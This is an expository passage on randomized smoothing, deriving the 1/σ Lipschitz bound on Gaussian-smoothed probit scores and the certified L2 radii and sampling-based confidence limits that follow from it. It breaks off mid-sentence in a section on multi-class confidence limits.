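# The Lipschitz interpretation of Gaussian-smoothed classifiers

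## What is a Gaussian-smoothed classifier, and what does Lipschitz mean?

A Gaussian-smoothed classifier makes many copies of an input, such as an image or any other list of numbers, and adds different random Gaussian noise to each. It then runs an existing classifier on every copy and returns the most common class. This method, called randomized smoothing, is useful because one can calculate a distance for each input within which provably no change to the input alters the returned class. The existing classifier can be of any kind, including a neural network too large to analyse directly.

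One way to prove this is to show that an average over Gaussian noise has a limited rate of change as the input moves. Mathematicians call a function with such a limit Lipschitz, after Rudolf Lipschitz.

### Adversarial perturbations and certificates

Modern image classifiers do well on ordinary test images and badly on images that somebody has altered on purpose. Given an image x that a neural network classifies correctly, an adversary can usually find a change δ so small that x + δ looks just like x to a person, yet the network puts x + δ in a different, wrong class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, call such a δ an adversarial perturbation. They measure its size by the L2 norm, the ordinary Euclidean length:

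‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + δ₂² + … + δ_d²)

where d is the number of coordinates in the input. With pixel values scaled to run from 0 to 1, a perturbation of length 1 could change a single pixel by all 255 of its brightness levels, or 100 pixels by about 25 levels each, or 1,000 pixels by about 8.

Most early defences trained networks to resist the attacks known at the time, and stronger attacks later broke many of them. Failing to find an adversarial perturbation doesn't prove that none exists. A certificate is a proof that, for one particular input x, the prediction stays the same everywhere within a stated L2 distance of x, called the certified radius. *RRISE* (2026), a paper on estimating such radii, notes that this guarantee covers every perturbation inside the radius, however it was produced, unlike defences that only hold up in tests.

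A certificate establishes that a prediction is stable, but the prediction may still be wrong. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on certified networks, points out that if a model is confidently wrong at x, the certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong throughout the neighbourhood. Certifying correctness would require knowing the true answer at the moment of prediction, so researchers usually report the share of test inputs that a model both classifies correctly and certifies at a given radius.

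Brau and colleagues also distinguish being robust from being certifiable. A network trained on heavily distorted images may be very hard to fool without there being any way to prove it. A linear classifier is certifiable, because a simple formula gives the exact distance from any input to its decision boundary, but that distance may be tiny.

### From a base classifier to a smoothed one

The base classifier is the classifier before any smoothing. It can be hard, returning a single class label, or soft, returning a probability for every class. Neural networks are naturally soft, because their last layer usually outputs class probabilities, from which the user picks the largest.

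The course notes *Lecture 14* (2019) explain how to convert between hard and soft classifiers. A hard classifier becomes soft by assigning probability 1 to its chosen class and 0 to the rest. A soft classifier becomes hard by keeping only the most probable class, which loses information because a 51–49 split and a 99–1 split produce the same label.

It is easiest to follow one class at a time. Fix a class, say "cat", and let f(x) be the number between 0 and 1 that the base classifier assigns to "cat" at input x. If the classifier is hard, f takes only the values 0 and 1. Now choose a noise level σ > 0 and let ε be a random vector whose coordinates are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, which in symbols is ε ~ N(0, σ²I). The smoothed class probability is the average

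p(x) = E[ f(x + ε) ]

For a hard base classifier, p(x) is the probability that a noisy copy of x gets the label "cat". For a soft one, it is the average score for "cat" over the noise. The smoothed classifier computes this value for every class and returns the class with the highest value. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) attack and train the soft version, which is easier to use with gradient methods, and certify the hard one.

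We can't compute p(x) exactly when f is a deep neural network, so in practice we estimate it by adding many random noise vectors to x and counting how often f returns the class in question. If f labels 900 of 1,000 noisy copies "cat", p(x) is about 0.9, and a real certificate has to allow for the sampling error. The theory treats p(x) as exact and deals with the sampling separately.

The noise is far larger than the perturbations it protects against. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 coordinates, so noise with σ = 0.5 in each coordinate typically has a length of about 194. The radii that Cohen and colleagues report for such images range from 0.5 to 3. Their intuition is that the large random perturbation drowns out the small adversarial one.

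### A step in one dimension

Suppose the input is a single number and the base classifier jumps at 0:

f(x) = 1 if x ≥ 0, and f(x) = 0 if x < 0

To smooth it, one needs the chance that x + ε lands at or above 0. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a standard Gaussian variable Z (mean 0, standard deviation 1) is at most z. This is the standard Gaussian cumulative distribution function, or CDF. Since ε behaves like σZ, the noisy input lands at or above 0 exactly when Z ≥ −x/σ. The bell curve is symmetric, so this has the same probability as Z ≤ x/σ, and therefore

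p(x) = Φ(x/σ)

The cliff has become an S-shaped ramp. With σ = 0.5, and with values of Φ from NIST's *Cumulative Distribution Function of the Standard Normal Distribution*, a table from the US standards institute, it looks like this:

| x | f(x) | x/σ | p(x) = Φ(x/σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0 | −1 | 0.159 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.500 |
| 0.25 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.691 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.841 |
| 1.0 | 1 | 2 | 0.977 |

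A larger σ stretches the ramp out sideways and a smaller one squeezes it back towards the original cliff.

The same curve appears in any number of dimensions when the base classifier is a half-space classifier, which outputs yes on one side of a flat boundary and no on the other. If the boundary is w·x + b = 0, Cohen and colleagues' calculation for linear classifiers gives p(x) = Φ((w·x + b)/(σ‖w‖₂)). Here (w·x + b)/‖w‖₂ is the distance from x to the boundary, with a minus sign on the "no" side, so p(x) depends on x only through this signed distance. Smoothing a two-class classifier of this kind doesn't change any of its labels.

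### The probit scale

The theory repeatedly uses two functions related to Φ. The standard Gaussian density φ(z) = e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) is the bell curve. It gives the slope of Φ at z and peaks at φ(0) ≈ 0.399. The inverse Φ⁻¹ takes a probability and returns the z at which Φ reaches that probability. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0, Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.99) ≈ 2.33, and by symmetry Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28.

Statisticians call Φ⁻¹ the probit function, short for "probability unit". Chester Bliss published the idea in 1934 to analyze data on the percentage of pests killed by a dose of pesticide. Applying Φ⁻¹ to a smoothed class probability p(x) gives the probit score Φ⁻¹(p(x)), which expresses the same information on a different scale.

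The same change in probability produces a larger change in the probit score near 0 and 1. Going from 0.5 to 0.9 raises the score by 1.28, and going from 0.9 to 0.99 raises it by 1.04, even though the probability rises by only 0.09. At probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, the score is minus and plus infinity. Gaussian noise can land anywhere, so p(x) equals 1 only in the trivial case where f equals 1 essentially everywhere, and likewise for 0.

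### What Lipschitz means

A function h that turns inputs into numbers is L-Lipschitz in L2 if, for every pair of inputs x and x′,

|h(x) − h(x′)| ≤ L ‖x − x′‖₂

The Lipschitz constant of h is the smallest L for which this holds. If L = 3, moving the input by 0.1 from any point in any direction changes h by at most 0.3.

A differentiable function h is L-Lipschitz if the length of its gradient never exceeds L. Along the straight line from x to x′, h changes no faster than the length of its gradient, so its total change is at most L times the distance between the two points. In the one-dimensional example, the slope of p is φ(x/σ)/σ. The slope is largest at the jump, where it equals 0.399/σ, so p is Lipschitz with that constant (about 0.8 when σ = 0.5).

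The base classifier in the example has no Lipschitz constant. The points t and −t on either side of the jump are 2t apart, and the values of f there differ by 1, so L would have to be at least 1/(2t), which grows without limit as t shrinks. Brau and colleagues point out that the labels of any classifier that uses more than one label also have no Lipschitz constant. Two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary have different labels, however close together they are. The scores from which the classifier picks its label can still change gradually, and a "Lipschitz classifier" is one whose scores are Lipschitz.

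### Margins and safe distances

The margin at an input is the gap between the highest class score and the next highest. If every class score is L-Lipschitz and the margin at x is m, the predicted class can't change within a distance of m/(2L) from x. Over any shorter distance, the top score falls by less than m/2 and every other score rises by less than m/2, so the same class still has the highest score. For example, with L = 0.5 and top scores of 0.8 and 0.3, the prediction stays the same for any move shorter than 0.5.

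Brau and colleagues have √2 in this formula where *Lecture 14* has 2, because their L limits how far the whole list of scores can move, measured as a single vector. The drop in one score and the rise in the other therefore count toward the same limit. The idea is otherwise the same.

A large margin is little evidence of robustness unless the network's Lipschitz constant is known. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary network, a ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2, but a perturbation of length about 0.07 reduced it to zero, a drop of well over 100 units of score per unit of distance. A network built to be 1-Lipschitz had a certified radius of about 0.24 on the same image, more than three times the distance at which the ordinary network failed.

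*Lecture 14* also shows that we can apply the same increasing function to every score, then use the margin and Lipschitz constant of the transformed scores. An increasing function never changes which score is largest, so a safe distance for the transformed scores is also safe for the original prediction. We can therefore choose the scale that best suits the scores, which for Gaussian smoothing is the probit scale.

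### The central result

For any base classifier with values between 0 and 1, and any noise level σ, the probit score Φ⁻¹(p(x)) changes by at most 1/σ per unit of L2 distance.

Salman and colleagues proved this for σ = 1, and the general case follows by rescaling. Cohen and colleagues also credit a 2019 paper by Levine and colleagues. Later papers often multiply through by σ. For example, *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2025) states that σΦ⁻¹(p(x)) is 1-Lipschitz.

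For example, suppose σ = 0.5, p(x) = 0.9 and the input moves by 0.25. The probit score starts at 1.28 and can shift by at most 0.25/0.5 = 0.5, so it stays between 0.78 and 1.78. Converting back with Φ, the new probability lies between about 0.78 and 0.96. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) gives bounds of this form. For any model and input, they depend only on the starting probability, the noise level and the distance.

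In the one-dimensional example the result is visible without any proof. There p(x) = Φ(x/σ), and applying Φ⁻¹ undoes Φ:

Φ⁻¹(p(x)) = x/σ

The probit transform turns the S-shaped ramp into a straight line of slope exactly 1/σ, so the smoothed step attains the Lipschitz bound at every point. The line also shows that the constant is 1/σ, not σ as *Lecture 14* misprints it, since more noise makes the probit score flatter. For a half-space classifier in any number of dimensions, σ times the probit score is the signed distance from x to the boundary.

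## How fast can a smoothed class probability change?

Smoothing a half-space classifier gives a probit score with slope exactly 1/σ. The region that a neural network labels "cat" can have a more complicated shape, with islands, holes and thin filaments. To show that no such shape makes the smoothed probability p change faster than it does for a half-space, we write the gradient of p as an average over the noise and find the largest value this average can take.

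### Stein's formula

Differentiating p(x) = E[f(x + ε)] directly would mean differentiating f. For a hard classifier that leads nowhere, since f is flat everywhere except at its decision boundary, where it jumps. Instead, write the average as an integral over the noisy input t = x + ε:

p(x) = ∫ f(t) g(t − x) dt

Here g is the density of the noise, g(z) = (2πσ²)^(−d/2) · e^(−‖z‖₂²/(2σ²)). Now x appears only inside g. Moving x slides a smooth, bell-shaped weighting across a fixed f, so the derivative falls on the bell and never on f. The gradient of g(t − x) with respect to x is g(t − x) · (t − x)/σ², and t − x is just ε again, so

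∇p(x) = E[ε f(x + ε)] / σ²

This is Stein's formula, after the statistician Charles Stein.

Taking the gradient inside the integral needs a justification, which *Lecture 14* skips as standard. The usual tool is the dominated convergence theorem, which *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (2019) uses for estimators of the same type. The theorem allows this if one integrable function bounds the derivative of the integrand for all x in a neighbourhood. Such a bound exists here because f is at most 1 and the derivative of a Gaussian density decays very quickly in the tails. The function f only needs to be measurable, a technical condition that any classifier one could program satisfies.

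The same reasoning applies to all higher derivatives. *Higher-Order Certification for Randomized Smoothing* (2020) points out that Gaussian smoothing gives a function with derivatives of every order even when the base classifier is discontinuous. The smoothness comes entirely from the noise. According to *Generalizing Stochastic Smoothing for Differentiation and Gradient Estimation* (2024), the argument fails if the noise density is discontinuous, as it is for uniform noise.

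For the one-dimensional step, only noise with ε ≥ −x counts, and the formula gives φ(x/σ)/σ. This matches the slope of Φ(x/σ).

When f is hard, the product εf(x + ε) in Stein's formula equals the noise vector ε if the noisy copy gets a "yes" and zero otherwise. The gradient is therefore p times the average noise vector among the "yes" votes, divided by σ². This average is zero if the "yes" votes are balanced around x, so p is flat there, but if they lean to one side, p rises towards that side.

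When f is smooth, the gradient of p also equals the average of ∇f(x + ε). Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) explain in *Tight Second-Order Certificates for Randomized Smoothing* why averaging sampled values of ∇f estimates this gradient poorly. A hard classifier has zero gradient at practically every sampled point, so the estimate would be zero everywhere. A soft classifier that climbs from 0 to 1 across a very thin layer is nearly as hard to estimate. In their example, one component of ∇f equals 2N with probability 1/(2N) and is otherwise zero. Its mean is 1, but N samples will more often than not all be zero. Averaging ε f(x + ε) avoids this problem and doesn't need the network's gradient. However, when Salman and colleagues used this method to attack smoothed classifiers, they found the attack quite weak, probably because the estimate varies too much from sample to sample.

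### A limit that holds everywhere

Choose a direction, given by a unit vector u. The rate at which p changes in that direction is

u·∇p(x) = E[(u·ε) f(x + ε)] / σ²

The component of the noise along u, u·ε, is a one-dimensional Gaussian with standard deviation σ, whatever the dimension of the input. The noise vector gets longer as the number of pixels grows, but its component along any fixed direction doesn't, so the bounds that follow don't depend on the dimension.

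Salman and colleagues' first lemma uses only the fact that f lies between 0 and 1. Replacing f by 1 and u·ε by its absolute value can only increase the average, so the rate is at most E|u·ε|/σ². The mean absolute value of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ is σ√(2/π), which gives

‖∇p(x)‖₂ ≤ √(2/π)/σ ≈ 0.80/σ

This is twice as large as it needs to be. To reach it, f would have to equal 1 where u·ε is positive and −1 where u·ε is negative, and f can't go below 0. The fix takes one line. Since u·ε has mean zero, subtracting a constant from f leaves the average unchanged:

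u·∇p(x) = E[(u·ε)(f(x + ε) − ½)] / σ²

The quantity f − ½ lies between −½ and ½, so the same estimate now gives half the previous bound:

‖∇p(x)‖₂ ≤ 1/(σ√(2π)) ≈ 0.40/σ

No smaller constant will do, because the smoothed step has exactly this slope at its jump.

Delattre, Araujo and colleagues (2023), in *The Lipschitz-Variance-Margin Tradeoff for Enhanced Randomized Smoothing*, reach the same constant with a mirror. They pair each noise vector ε with its reflection ε′ in the plane perpendicular to u. The two are equally likely and have opposite components along u, so the rate depends only on the difference f(x + ε) − f(x + ε′), which is at most 1 in size. They credit the factor of two to an extra assumption, that the base classifier is itself Lipschitz, though with a constant as large as one likes. But the reflection step needs only the range of f, so the constant holds for discontinuous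 classifiers too. (A known Lipschitz constant for f does improve the bound further.)

*GREAT Score* (2023), a paper on measuring robustness with generative models, still uses the looser constant, which it takes from *Lecture 14*. A certificate based on this constant is valid, but the distances it certifies as safe are half as long as the sharp constant would allow.

### The limit at a given probability

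The bound 0.40/σ can be reached only at p = 0.5. Suppose that p(x) = 0.99, so the classifier returns "no" for only 1% of the noise. The noise averages to zero, so the "yes" and "no" noise vectors make equal and opposite contributions to that average, and we can compute the gradient's length from the "no" vectors. It is 1 − p times the length of the average "no" vector, divided by σ². That average is longest when the "no" vectors are the 1% of the noise farthest out in a single direction. Gaussian noise is rarely far out, so even these vectors are on average only 2.67σ away in that direction. The gradient can therefore be at most 0.01 × 2.67/σ ≈ 0.027/σ, about a fifteenth of the general limit.

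For the general case, fix x, the direction u and the value p. Among all functions f with values between 0 and 1 whose average over the noise is p, which one makes E[(u·ε) f(x + ε)] largest? Salman and colleagues' second lemma rests on the answer, which is the half-space classifier h:

h(x + ε) = 1 if u·ε ≥ c, and 0 otherwise, with c = −σΦ⁻¹(p)

This choice of c makes the probability of a "yes" exactly p.

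An example shows why a half-space classifier gives the largest gradient for a given p. Let σ = 1, and let f output "yes" when u·ε lies between −0.674 and 0.674. Half of the noise falls in this band, so p = 0.5, and the gradient is zero by symmetry. Now move the "yes" outputs from the left half of the band, which holds a quarter of the probability, to the region beyond 0.674, which also holds a quarter. The probability p is still 0.5, but f is now a half-space classifier that outputs "yes" only when u·ε is positive. The average of (u·ε)f has risen from 0 to 0.399, the largest value possible.

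The same exchange works for any f:

1. Inside the half-space h equals 1, so f is at most h. Outside it h equals 0, so f is at least h.
2. Both functions average to p. Whatever f lacks inside the half-space, it must therefore have in excess outside.
3. Move the excess inside to fill the gap. Each bit of it goes from a place where u·ε < c to a place where u·ε ≥ c, so the average of (u·ε)f can't fall.
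4. After the move f has turned into h, so the original f did no better than h.

The argument also fits in one line:

E[(u·ε)(h − f)] = E[(u·ε − c)(h − f)] ≥ 0

The two averages are equal because h − f averages to zero, so subtracting c doesn't change the result. The second average can't be negative because its two factors are both at least zero inside the half-space and both at most zero outside. It equals zero only if f agrees with h except on a set of zero volume, so the half-space is essentially the only maximiser. The same reasoning underlies the Neyman–Pearson lemma on the best test between two hypotheses.

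It remains to compute the winning value. For a standard Gaussian Z, the average of Z over the part where Z ≥ a, counting the rest as zero, is φ(a). Scaling by σ gives σφ(c/σ), which equals σφ(Φ⁻¹(p)) because φ is symmetric. Dividing by σ², and choosing u to point along the gradient, we get

‖∇p(x)‖₂ ≤ I(p(x))/σ, where I(p) = φ(Φ⁻¹(p))

The function I is the Gaussian profile. It peaks at p = 0.5, is symmetric about that point, and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1.

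| p | Φ⁻¹(p) | I(p) | Largest gradient when σ = 0.5 | Slope of Φ⁻¹ at p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.399 | 0.80 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.175 | 0.35 | 5.7 |
| 0.99 | 2.33 | 0.0267 | 0.053 | 37.5 |

I(p) reaches its maximum, φ(0) = 1/√(2π), at p = 0.5, where the new bound gives the same sharp constant as the previous one.

### Why the probit scale

The last column of the table is one divided by the third. To see why, start from Φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) = p and differentiate both sides. The chain rule gives φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) times the derivative of Φ⁻¹, and this product must equal 1. So the derivative of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1/I(p). Applying the chain rule again, now to the probit score,

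‖∇Φ⁻¹(p(x))‖₂ = ‖∇p(x)‖₂ / I(p(x)) ≤ 1/σ

Where p must change slowly, the probit function stretches it by exactly enough to compensate, and the limit becomes the same everywhere.

The probit scale is the only one with a constant speed limit, up to a change of unit and a shift of the zero point. Suppose we rescale the smoothed probability p(x) with a smooth, increasing function m. The speed limit of m(p(x)) is then m′(p) · I(p)/σ, and a half-space classifier reaches it at every p. For this limit to be a constant L, m′(p) must equal Lσ/I(p). Integrating gives m(p) = LσΦ⁻¹(p) + C, where Φ⁻¹ is the probit function and C is a constant.

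The log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), also stretches probabilities near 0 and 1, but it stretches them too much to have a Lipschitz constant that works for every base classifier. Its derivative is 1/(p(1 − p)), so the speed limit on this scale is 1.60/σ at p = 0.5, 1.95/σ at 0.9 and 2.69/σ at 0.99, and it grows without bound as p approaches 1. For p itself, the constant 0.40/σ is valid everywhere but is much larger than the actual speed limit when p is close to 0 or 1.

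Salman and colleagues say that their two lemmas give the same guarantee when the top two class probabilities are close together. This is true only if the first lemma uses the sharp constant and both probabilities are near 0.5. With the printed constant, the first lemma gives half the distance that the second does near 0.5.

### From the gradient to any two points

The calculation divides by I(p), which is zero when p is 0 or 1. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (2026), which applies the same lemma to a robustness score for a network's internal features, assumes that the smoothed value lies strictly between 0 and 1. This assumption excludes only a trivial case, since the smoothed probability reaches 0 or 1 only when f is essentially constant, which makes p constant too.

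In every other case the probit score is differentiable everywhere and its gradient is never longer than 1/σ, so for any two inputs x and x′

|Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − Φ⁻¹(p(x′))| ≤ ‖x − x′‖₂ / σ

which is the central result.

The linear bounds give weaker guarantees. In the earlier example, with p(x) = 0.9, σ = 0.5 and a move of length 0.25, the probit bound kept p above 0.78. The sharp linear constant guarantees only that p stays above 0.70, and the first lemma only that it stays above 0.50.

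On the probit scale, the limit on the rate of change is the same along the whole path, so we can multiply it by the distance. The limit for p itself rises as p drops towards 0.5. Multiplying the table's entry for 0.9 by the distance therefore underestimates the possible fall, giving 0.35 × 0.25 ≈ 0.09 and a floor of 0.81, which is too high.

### The two papers of 2019

Two groups independently brought this result into machine learning. Salman and colleagues put the gradient argument in an appendix, as a shorter derivation of Cohen and colleagues' certified radius. Levine, Singla and Feizi (2019), in *Certifiably Robust Interpretation in Deep Learning*, needed the result for saliency maps, which mark how much each pixel contributes to a network's prediction. They wanted to guarantee that the most important pixels in a smoothed map would still rank near the top after somebody altered the image.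 Cohen and colleagues had compared the probabilities of mutually exclusive classes. The entries of a saliency map are numbers between 0 and 1 with no such relation, so Levine and colleagues needed a statement about any single function with values in that range.

Their 2019 proof compares two points directly and never takes a gradient. They first replace the soft function by a random hard one, which returns 1 with probability f(x) and 0 otherwise, and so has the same average. Then they fix an input x and a displacement δ, and consider two half-spaces with boundaries perpendicular to δ. Both have probability p under the noise around x, but a move by δ heads away from one and deeper into the other. By a lemma of Cohen and colleagues, no function that averages p around x can have an average around x + δ below that of the first half-space or above that of the second. This gives

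Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)) − ‖δ‖₂/σ) ≤ p(x + δ) ≤ Φ(Φ⁻¹(p(x)) + ‖δ‖₂/σ)

and applying Φ⁻¹ throughout gives the Lipschitz bound.

Levine and colleagues state the constant as 1/σ for every noise level, and note in a footnote that Salman and colleagues had recently and independently published a different proof. The 2020 paper by Levine and colleagues credits both works, and its appendix has a third proof, which reduces the problem to one dimension by averaging out every coordinate except the one along the displacement. Mathematicians already knew the inequality in another form, from the study of heat flow.

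### Checking the constant

The misprint "σ-Lipschitz" in *Lecture 14* also appears in *Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023). Checking the units reveals the error. The probit score has no units, while the distance between two inputs has the units of the input, such as pixel brightness. The score's Lipschitz constant must therefore have the inverse of those units. Since σ has the same units as the input, the constant should contain 1/σ rather than σ.

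The misprinted limit is false when σ is below 1, and true but looser than necessary when σ is above 1. The two constants are equal only at σ = 1, the case both texts use for the main proof.

The mistake is in the last step, where both extend the result from σ = 1 to other noise levels. They define a rescaled classifier f̃(z) = f(z/σ) and smooth it with noise of standard deviation 1. But a unit of noise in z is 1/σ units in the original input, so this describes a classifier smoothed at noise level 1/σ, for which σ is the correct constant. The substitution should be f̃(z) = f(σz). Smoothing this classifier with unit noise gives a function that equals p(x) at z = x/σ and whose probit score changes by at most 1 per unit of z. One unit of z is σ units of x, so the probit score of p changes by at most 1/σ per unit of x.

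## How does the Lipschitz bound give a certified radius?

The Lipschitz bound limits how much each class's probit score can change when the input moves a given distance. The certified radius is the shortest distance at which, under this bound, another class's score could equal the top class's score.

For example, a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.5 might assign the input x a probability of p_A = 0.9 for the top class A and p_B = 0.05 for the runner-up B, with the remaining 0.05 split among several minor classes.

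### The one-class radius

Class probabilities add up to 1, so A wins wherever its probability is above ½. Because Φ⁻¹(½) = 0, this is the same as saying that A wins wherever its probit score is positive. Now move the input from x to x + δ:

1. By the Lipschitz bound, A's probit score at x + δ is at least Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖₂/σ.
2. This lower bound is positive as long as ‖δ‖₂ < σΦ⁻¹(p_A).
3. Within that distance A's probability stays above ½, so A still wins.

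The one-class radius is therefore

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A)

In the example it is 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. The formula only gives a radius when p_A is above ½.

### The two-class radius

The one-class argument allows for the worst case, in which all the votes that A loses go to a single rival that already holds every other vote. If we know that the runner-up has only 5%, we can do better with the margin rule, which makes the top class safe within a distance of the margin divided by 2L. *Lecture 14* states the rule as a general lemma for scores rescaled by any increasing function m. If m(p_c(x)) is L-Lipschitz for every class c, A stays the top class for every perturbation δ with

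‖δ‖₂ < (m(p_A) − m(p_B)) / (2L)

For Gaussian smoothing we take m = Φ⁻¹ and L = 1/σ. A's probit score then falls by at most ‖δ‖₂/σ and every other class's rises by at most as much, so A stays on top for any distance below

R = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

In the example, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.64) = 0.73. In the worst case, A and B each have a probability of about 43% at that distance. The inequality is strict because the two classes can tie at exactly the radius.

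Cohen and colleagues first derived this radius without the Lipschitz bound, and proved that no larger one follows from p_A and p_B alone.

The two-class radius is never smaller than the one-class radius. The runner-up's probability p_B is at most 1 − p_A, and setting p_B = 1 − p_A in the two-class formula gives the one-class radius, σΦ⁻¹(p_A), because Φ⁻¹(1 − p_A) = −Φ⁻¹(p_A). The two-class formula also works when no class has a majority. With p_A = 0.4, p_B = 0.1 and σ = 0.5, it gives a radius of 0.26, while the one-class formula gives none.

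Both radii are proportional to σ, but more noise usually makes the base classifier less consistent. If doubling σ from 0.5 to 1 lowered p_A from 0.9 to 0.7, the one-class radius would shrink from 0.64 to 0.52. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, σ = 0.25 worked best for certifying a radius of 0.5, and σ = 1 worked best for a radius of 3. The smoothed classifier's ordinary accuracy was 67% with σ = 0.25 and 44% with σ = 1.

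### What the probit scale adds

The lemma also works with no transform at all, so that m(p) = p. The sharp Lipschitz constant is then L = 1/(σ√(2π)), about 0.80 in the example, and the radius is 0.85/(2 × 0.80) = 0.53. With the looser constant √(2/π)/σ, it is only 0.27. (*Lecture 14* prints this last radius with σ in the denominator. The correct form is σ√(π/8)(p_A − p_B).)

The linear and probit radii move apart as the classifier becomes more consistent. For σ = 0.5 and only two classes, so that p_B = 1 − p_A, they are:

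| p_A | Probit radius | Linear radius, sharp constant | Linear radius, looser constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.127 | 0.125 | 0.063 |
| 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.99 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 0.31 |
| 0.999 | 1.55 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 0.9999 | 1.86 | 0.63 | 0.31 |

The linear radius can't exceed σ√(π/2), about 1.25σ, because the gap between two probabilities is at most 1. The probit radius accounts for how probabilities change more slowly near 1, and it grows without limit as p_A approaches 1.

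Even with the sharp constant, the remark by Salman and colleagues that the two bounds agree for small gaps holds only when p_A and p_B are near ½. With p_A = 0.51, p_B = 0.49 and σ = 0.5, both radii are 0.0125. With many classes, the top two might instead have probabilities of 0.11 and 0.09. The gap is still 0.02, so the sharp linear radius is still 0.0125, but the probit radius is 0.029, more than twice as large.

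### Estimating p_A by sampling

For a neural network, we can only estimate p_A and p_B from random samples. *Lecture 14* puts the sample averages into the formula, which is fine for illustration but doesn't give a certificate. A sample average is too high about half the time, and the resulting radius is then too large.

Cohen and colleagues instead replace p_A by a lower confidence limit, a number calculated from the samples that exceeds the true p_A with probability at most α. Since Φ⁻¹ is increasing, a limit below the true p_A gives a radius below the true one. Their procedure has two stages:

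1. Run the base classifier on 100 noisy copies of x and take the most common class as the guess for A.
2. Run it on 100,000 new noisy copies, count the votes for A, and compute the lower confidence limit.
3. If the limit is above ½, return A and the one-class radius at that limit. Otherwise abstain.

The second stage needs new samples because the most common class in a batch tends to be overrepresented in that batch, so reusing the same votes would bias the estimate upwards. A wrong guess in the first stage does little harm, since the wrong class's lower confidence limit will rarely exceed ½ in the second stage, and the procedure abstains when it doesn't.

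With α = 0.001, the chance of returning an invalid radius is at most 0.1% for each input. Cohen and colleagues certified 500 ImageNet images, so the expected number of invalid radii is at most 0.5. *Double Down on Defense* (2026) applies the same two-stage sampling to perceptual hashes, which are image fingerprints for recognising altered copies of a picture.

The usual confidence limit is the Clopper–Pearson limit. If A gets k votes out of n, it is the smallest p at which k or more votes would still have a probability of α. Software computes it as the α-quantile of a Beta distribution with parameters k and n − k + 1. If exactly 90% of the samples vote for A in the running example, the limits and radii at α = 0.001 are:

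| Samples | Lower limit on p_A | One-class radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.775 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 0.867 | 0.56 |
| 10,000 | 0.890 | 0.61 |
| 100,000 | 0.897 | 0.63 |

With exact knowledge of p_A the radius would be 0.64, so beyond 10,000 samples there is little left to gain for this input.

The number of samples limits the radius that can be certified. If all n samples vote for A, the Clopper–Pearson lower limit on p is α^(1/n), the value at which the probability of a unanimous vote, pⁿ, equals α. For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001, the limit is 0.99993 and the radius is 3.8σ. This is the largest radius that 100,000 samples can certify at this α, even if the base classifier returns A everywhere and the true radius is infinite. Graphs of certified accuracy against radius therefore drop suddenly to zero at this point.

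Raising the ceiling is expensive because the tail of a Gaussian is so thin. A radius of 3σ needs about 5,100 unanimous samples, 4σ about 218,000 and 5σ about 24 million. (Cohen and colleagues give roughly 100,000 for 4σ, which is about half the number required.)

Voráček (2024), in *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, shows that the Clopper–Pearson limit is more conservative than necessary. The vote count is a whole number, so only n + 1 limits are possible, and for most values of p the chance of error is below α. When p is above α^(1/n), the limit can never exceed p. Voráček adds a random number W, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, to the calculation, which makes the chance of error exactly α. No other valid method gives tighter limits.

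The improvement at 100,000 samples is small. If all the samples agree, the limit becomes (α/W)^(1/n), and a typical draw of W = 0.5 raises the maximum radius from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. One time in a thousand, W is below α and the limit jumps to 1, giving an infinite radius. This is statistically valid because the probability of error is exactly the permitted one, but the extra radius comes from the draw of W, not from anything about the input.

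A certificate also applies to the exact smoothed classifier, whose predictions users can only estimate from a limited number of samples. Just inside the radius, A's probability may be only slightly above ½, so a user may find no clear winner and have to abstain. Cohen and colleagues point out that an adversary could cause this on purpose.

### Which votes to count

The Lipschitz bound applies to the average over the noise of one fixed function with values between 0 and 1. Code can easily break this condition. *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) examines the published code of AuditVotes, a method that discards the base classifier's low-confidence predictions before counting votes. The code divides A's votes by the number of samples it kept instead of the number it drew, then applies σΦ⁻¹ to the resulting confidence limit.

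That fraction is a ratio of two smoothed probabilities, and the 1/σ bound doesn't hold for such a ratio. Suppose the classifier is confident on 10% of the noisy copies, and 99% of these go to A and 1% to B. Using the ratio of 0.99 would wrongly give a radius of 2.33σ. To get a valid radius, we count "confident and A" as one class and "confident and B" as another. Their probabilities, 0.099 and 0.001, are averages over all the noise, and they rank A and B in the same order as the ratios do. The two-class formula then gives a radius of 0.90σ.

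### Confidence limits for several classes

The one-class radius needs only one confidence limit, while the two-class radius also needs an upper limit on p_B, the largest probability among the other classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so any of 999 could be the true runner-up.

The cautious solution is the Bonferroni correction, which gives each class its own limit with a failure probability of α/1,000, so the chance that any limit fails is at most α. With α = 0.001, each limit has at most a one-in-a-million chance of failing and lies about 4.75 standard errors from the observed share, compared with 3.09 for a single limit.

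Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, reduce the number of limits by grouping classes into buckets:

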